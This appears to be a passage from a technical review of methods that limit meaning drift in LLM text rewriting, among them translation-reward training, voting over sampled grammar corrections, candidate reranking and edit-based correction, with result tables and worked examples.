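A prompt describes the desired rewrite but gives the model no feedback on whether it succeeded. Lyu, Song and colleagues argue in *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) that this lack of feedback makes prompted rewriting unreliable. In their experiments, one model rewrites a text to make it easier to translate, and a second model translates the rewrite. A scoring model then compares that translation with the original text and a human translation of it. An added or lost claim should lower the score, but awkward wording can lower it too.

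Rewrites by a small prompted Qwen3 model lowered the main translation score for all six translation models. With Gemma 3 27B as the translator, the score was 49.2 without rewriting, 48.9 when the prompt asked for text that is easy to translate, and 43.9 when it asked for a paraphrase. With paraphrases from a Qwen3 model almost 60 times as large, the score was only slightly higher, at 44.4. Part of the drop may not reflect worse translations, because a good paraphrase can lead to a translation that is less similar to the reference.

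The researchers then trained the small model with the improvement in translation as its reward, and its score with the same translator rose to 50.0. This score may favour the trained rewriter because they used a smaller version of the same scoring model for training. However, an LLM judge that saw no reference also found fewer errors with rewriting than without. The trained model returned the source unchanged less often than one trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

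This is the most direct of these rewards for preserving meaning, but it requires a lot of data and computation. Training used about 21,000 texts with human translations, and the second model has to translate every rewrite during training. The reward also has a narrow use. A text can become easier to translate and still lose a nuance that the scoring model does not detect.

### Chance variation between samples

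A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so one request can produce different rewrites. Goto and colleagues assume that a real error leads to much the same correction each time, while needless rephrasing varies. Their method has the model correct a sentence several times and keeps only the edits that appear in at least a set number of the corrected versions.

Take the made-up sentence "She buy a big cup of coffees and walk to work" again, with three candidate corrections:

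- "She buys a big mug of coffee and walks to work."
- "She buys a large cup of coffee and walks to work."
- "She buys a big cup of coffees and walks to her office."

| Edit | Votes | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| "buy" to "buys" | 3 | Yes |
| "walk" to "walks" | 3 | Yes |
| "coffees" to "coffee" | 2 | Yes |
| "cup" to "mug" | 1 | No |
| "big" to "large" | 1 | No |
| "work" to "her office" | 1 | No |

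With a threshold of two votes, the result is "She buys a big cup of coffee and walks to work", which is correct. Choosing the best whole candidate could not produce this sentence, because every candidate contains a needless edit. With a threshold of three, "coffees" stays uncorrected.

Goto and colleagues used eight candidates and four examples in each prompt, and chose the threshold for each model and dataset on separate development data. These are the changes compared with a single output, in percent:

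| Model and text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web text | 19.8 to 37.9 | 61.5 to 33.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, web text | 29.4 to 40.8 | 63.9 to 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, web text | 36.0 to 42.0 | 53.5 to 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BEA-2019 | 52.3 to 66.9 | 61.6 to 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, BEA-2019 | 58.4 to 65.0 | 64.4 to 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BEA-2019 | 54.8 to 73.8 | 62.9 to 53.7 |

Voting raised precision and lowered recall in every case. Llama lost almost half of its correct edits on the web text, but it also made only about a fifth as many edits without a match in the reference. Part of that improvement comes from removing stray remarks. Voting also made results depend less on the wording of the prompt. Across ten prompts for Gemma on the BEA-2019 development set, the average F0.5 rose from 43.9 to 50.7 and the standard deviation halved.

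These results also show that chance doesn't explain all of the drift. On the web text, all three models did best when an edit needed all eight votes, yet about three in five of these unanimous edits still had no match in the reference. Some may be corrections the human missed. The rest are changes the model makes every time, so voting can't remove them.

Besides missing errors, the method requires eight outputs per sentence and works less well on texts that need many corrections. On JFLEG, which allows fluency edits, voting lowered the F0.5 of Gemma 2 9B from 70.8 to 68.5. Applying the method to longer rewrites would be harder, since two good paraphrases of a paragraph may have few edits in common.

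#### Choosing a whole candidate

An older approach generates several rewrites and picks one. Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky (2022), in *Prompt-and-Rerank*, did this for style transfer with small models that had no instruction tuning, using zero-shot and few-shot prompts. They multiplied three numbers for each candidate:

score = fluency × strength of the new style × similarity to the source

Because the scores are multiplied, a candidate with almost no similarity to the source should lose even if it is fluent. But similarity is measured with BERTScore, which hardly changes when "no" is removed from a sentence.

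Fluency can also outweigh everything else in the formula. It is the probability that a language model assigns to the whole text, so every extra word lowers it. If each word has a probability of about 0.1, keeping a two-word qualifier makes the fluency about 100 times smaller, while dropping the qualifier might lower the BERTScore by a few percent. The formula then favours the candidate without the qualifier. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that fluency penalises long texts and rare words, and also tried leaving it out.

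One of their sample outputs turns a positive review negative. The source praises the staff and a location "right in the heart of old town". The rewrite calls the staff terrible and puts the place "in the middle of nowhere". The task was to reverse the opinion, but the rewrite also changes where the place is.

Choosing among many outputs also reduced side effects in the steerability study, so the model could already produce better rewrites. But good ones were rare, and doubling the number of outputs never lowered the median error by more than 0.03.

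### Writing out the whole text again

Chatbots may drift because they usually write out the whole text again, even to correct a typo, so every sentence is another chance for a change. A person would change only the misspelled word. This explanation is intuitive, but few studies have tested it directly.

The closest one for opinionated writing is *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to make rude or confused arguments more appropriate through separate edits that a user can accept or reject one by one. An edit passes if the new sentence is similar enough in meaning to the old one, is at least as fluent, and changes the text in a pattern typical of human editors. The reward has two parts:

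reward = α × appropriateness of the edited argument + (1 − α) × share of edits that pass

The program applies only the passing edits before it scores appropriateness. Suppose four of five edits pass, a share of 0.8, the edited argument scores 0.6 for appropriateness, and α is 0.5. The reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. A model that makes the argument polite by replacing its content gets a lower reward, because edits that stray too far from the source fail and the program doesn't apply them.

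The trained model produced more human-like edits than earlier systems that rewrote the whole argument. But those systems used an older base model and different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing in parts. The new model also needed several rounds to come close to full rewriting on appropriateness, and over those rounds its small edits added up to changes in meaning. The similarity test is also lenient. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings and set the threshold at 0.68, apparently so that about 99% of human edits would pass, but many reversed claims would pass too.

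Li and colleagues' work on correcting facts includes a cleaner comparison. A fact-checking program found false statements in a text and suggested replacements. One method inserted the replacements directly, while in the other, the Dr Genré model rewrote the text using them as a guide.

| Measure | Inserting the replacements | Rewriting the text |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections made as instructed | 0.92 | 0.79 |
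| Coherence | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Edit ratio | 0.011 | 0.027 |

Inserting the replacements followed the instructions better and changed less than half as much text, but it often left the text contradicting itself.

One example shows why both methods can fail. The source describes the East Asia Summit, a forum for Asia-Pacific leaders, and wrongly says that the United States is not a member. The fact-checker corrects that sentence, but the next paragraph repeats the error, saying that the country plays an important role "even though it is not a member". Inserting only that correction would make the text contradict itself. The rewriting model removes the repeated error, as a careful editor would.

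But the same rewrite also changes a claim that nobody had flagged. In the source, the United States "announced that it would provide" $113 million for infrastructure in 2018. In the rewrite, it "provided" the money that year, which turns a promise into a completed payment. Li and colleagues write that the rewrite makes no unnecessary modifications.

Editing in parts therefore protects the text outside each edit, but a correction can require changes elsewhere. It also doesn't protect the meaning within the edit. *Reviser* (2026), which describes a small model that edits text by moving a cursor, warns that small, targeted changes can alter what a text means or whom it credits. File-editing tools didn't help in the tests of repeated editing either, though the models often used them to regenerate whole files.
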